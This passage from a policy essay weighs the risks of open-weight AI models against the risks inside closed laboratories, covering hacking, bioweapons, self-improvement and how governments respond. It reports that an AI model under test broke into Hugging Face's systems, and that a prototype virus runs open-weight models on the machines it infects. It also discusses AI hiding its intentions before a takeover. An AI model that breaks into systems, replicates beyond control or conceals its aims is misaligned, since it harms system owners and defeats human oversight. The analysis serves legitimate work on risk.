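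Computing power limits what most people could do even with an open model as good as Anthropic's. In a simple model Cotra uses, where researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter about equally, someone with the same AI researchers but a hundredth of the computing would progress a tenth as fast. The danger through this route therefore comes mainly from governments and large companies that have plenty of chips but lack a strong model. If open models trail by the usual four to ten months, counting from October 2026, one as useful to researchers as Anthropic's would arrive between February and August 2027. That forecast may be too early because Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

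#### Running without an owner, and weapons research

Evidence on autonomous replication is more direct. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers at the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere built a prototype computer virus in which open-weight models direct the attack and run on the machines it infects. This meets part of Greenblatt's condition in an experiment, but it doesn't establish that such a program could survive for months while people tried to remove it, or adapt as they improved their defenses. Since the condition includes adaptation, open models seem to be approaching it but have not clearly reached it.

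Published tests provide the least evidence about weapons research. The large trials measure whether novices can follow established laboratory methods, while Greenblatt's condition is about helping capable people develop something new. AI agents chose experiments poorly on *LabBench*, which is mildly reassuring, but that test covers drug discovery and genomics, and closed models got the best scores.

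Greenblatt doubted that large companies or governments would want to publish models with these capabilities, so he saw little need to campaign against publication. He acknowledged that they might underestimate a model or have commercial reasons to publish it anyway. Both concerns look stronger now that GLM-5.3's hacking ability has surprised Z.ai, which still planned to publish the weights two weeks after launch.

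### Alexander's case for waiting

In August 2026, Alexander argued that people worried about existential risk should not try to stop open releases yet. His argument doesn't depend on open models being safe. It has these steps:

1. Governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly after them, as they did after September 11 and Covid-19.
2. Campaigning for early action is therefore costly and usually fails, so it makes sense only if waiting for the first harm would be too late.
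3. Harm from open models will start small. Criminals will break into companies, or an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two.
4. Governments will then restrict open models before anything much worse happens.
5. People concerned about existential risk should therefore state their predictions honestly but save their political influence for other causes.

Alexander treats AI takeover differently because it might come without warning. A sufficiently intelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning, and preparing for a takeover could take years of research. He still doesn't expect open models to be the main source of this danger. They trail the best closed models by about six months, so if those closed models were safe, they would have time to warn people and help them prepare.

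The first step is less certain than it looks. Alexander counts the July 2026 incident, in which an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, as an example of people reacting after the event. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its security. Members of Congress introduced a bill requiring shutdown controls, but introducing a bill takes little effort. Mowshowitz also expects smaller disasters before a complete loss of control, but he took the weak response to the Hugging Face attack as a sign that governments wouldn't act seriously until people got hurt.

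A ban after a small attack would also leave the model used in that attack in circulation. Alexander's approach works only if governments react while the best published model is still far from enabling a mass-casualty attack. They would have to persuade other countries to do the same, since a ban in the United States wouldn't apply to a laboratory in Beijing.

The third step, that harm will start small, is convincing for hacking, where attacks are already frequent and most victims recover. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so this part of Alexander's forecast may soon be tested in practice.

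The argument that smaller attacks would give warning before a catastrophic one is weaker for infectious disease. Alexander writes that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective. If "twice as effective" means twice as many deaths per attack, people will notice. If it means that an attempt succeeds 2 times in 10,000 instead of once, nobody will notice until the first success, which could be a pandemic. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so anthrax attacks can get deadlier gradually, but attacks with a contagious disease could fail completely many times before one kills millions.

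Alexander also points out that the non-state biological attacks on Wikipedia's list killed a median of zero people. This is good evidence about a typical attack, but a median doesn't depend on how deadly the worst few cases are, and those account for most of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate.

### If attacks are too rare to give a warning

Alexander names the strongest objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempts at all between the time AI doubles an attack's effectiveness and the time it multiplies it by a thousand. How likely this is depends on the length of that interval and the number of attempts. If attempts occur at random and at a steady rate,

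chance of no attempt = e^(−attempts per year × years)

| Length of the interval | One attempt every five years | One attempt a year | Five attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 1 year | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2 years | 67% | 14% | Below 0.01% |

With one attempt every five years, even a two-year interval would probably pass without any warning. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they count attempts that would warn nobody, such as a plot that failed quietly with advice from a model on a private server. An attempt serves as a warning only if investigators discover it and work out that AI contributed.

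Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. Both claims are plausible. But more frequent attacks would give better warning only because the risk itself would be higher. And laws passed in response to hacking might address only hacking, as the voluntary American testing framework of June 2026 does, so the government might not act on biological risks until another disaster.

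So far the warning he describes hasn't come. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2026, treats the first major attack as still ahead and makes nine testable predictions about it. Predictions of that kind would make Alexander's approach safer. If governments decided now which incidents should trigger a restriction, they would be less likely to explain one away or spend months arguing about whether AI was to blame.

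### Forecasts that leave out open models

Some influential accounts of AI's future barely consider open release. The February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticizes Amodei's nearly 20,000-word *The Adolescence of Technology* for never mentioning open models. It makes the same complaint about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. The essay argues that even perfect control by a company over its own systems would do nothing about open models run by people who take no precautions.

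Kokotajlo had replied to an earlier version of the complaint. He guessed that in 2028 a minor laboratory might publish a model as good as the best of February 2027, but said that by then governments and companies would have an "army of superintelligences". He thought these systems would probably detect a terrorist group building a biological weapon and know how to limit the damage if the group succeeded. He added that he was not confident.

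His critic objects that this defense requires worldwide surveillance, which no country could impose alone and which might itself lead to permanent tyranny. The timing is also doubtful, because models that give some help with biology have arrived before the superintelligences that are supposed to protect everyone. Kokotajlo's guess implies that open models lag closed ones by 11 to 22 months, which is longer than almost all recent measurements. If the lag stays at only six months, the defenders have much less time to build anything. But if AI speeds up research as quickly as METR's findings suggest it might, even six months could put closed systems very far ahead, which would support his argument.

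The criticism of Amodei is partly out of date. In his July reply to the industry letter on open weights, he named misuse and alignment failures as his secondary concern and said open models may carry a higher risk of both. His primary concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military domination or repression. Such a government could keep its model secret, so Anthropic considers the choice between open and closed weights irrelevant to that threat. This ranking suits the company's commercial interests, but the reasoning behind it is sound, if limited.

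### The danger inside closed laboratories

The programmer antirez goes further and calls open weights the least serious of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while its staff test a new model, as in the Hugging Face incident. Developers publish open models only after testing, and usually after people have used similar closed ones for some time. A closed model is also only a few terabytes of data, so one employee with the wrong goals could leak it.

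He makes a good point about leaks. A leaked model could be the newest and strongest, and defenders would not have the usual months to prepare. But whoever steals a model may keep it private, while anyone can download an open one. The comparison with earlier closed models also ignores the safeguards on those models. Developers of open models face the same danger of accidents during testing, since they have to build and test their models before publishing them.

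*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) makes a stronger case by focusing on self-improvement. If AI builds better AI, which then does the same, the most dangerous systems will appear first where the best models and the most computing power are, inside the leading closed companies. On this view, it is necessary to stop frontier development, and banning open models would not do that. The author discloses working for a company that serves open models.

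METR's study supports the claim about where the danger begins. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was still examining his company. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. No open model has produced comparable evidence.

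The danger from open models can still be significant even if the danger inside closed laboratories is greater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a closed developer fatally losing control of its AI and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance that an open model later causes the same disaster. The total risk is 14.5%. Eliminating the risk from closed laboratories would reduce the total to 5%, all of it from open models. It could fall further only if the safe closed systems also protected people from the open ones, as Alexander and Kokotajlo both hope. For that to work, the closed systems would have to be far enough ahead, and people would have to trust whoever controlled them.
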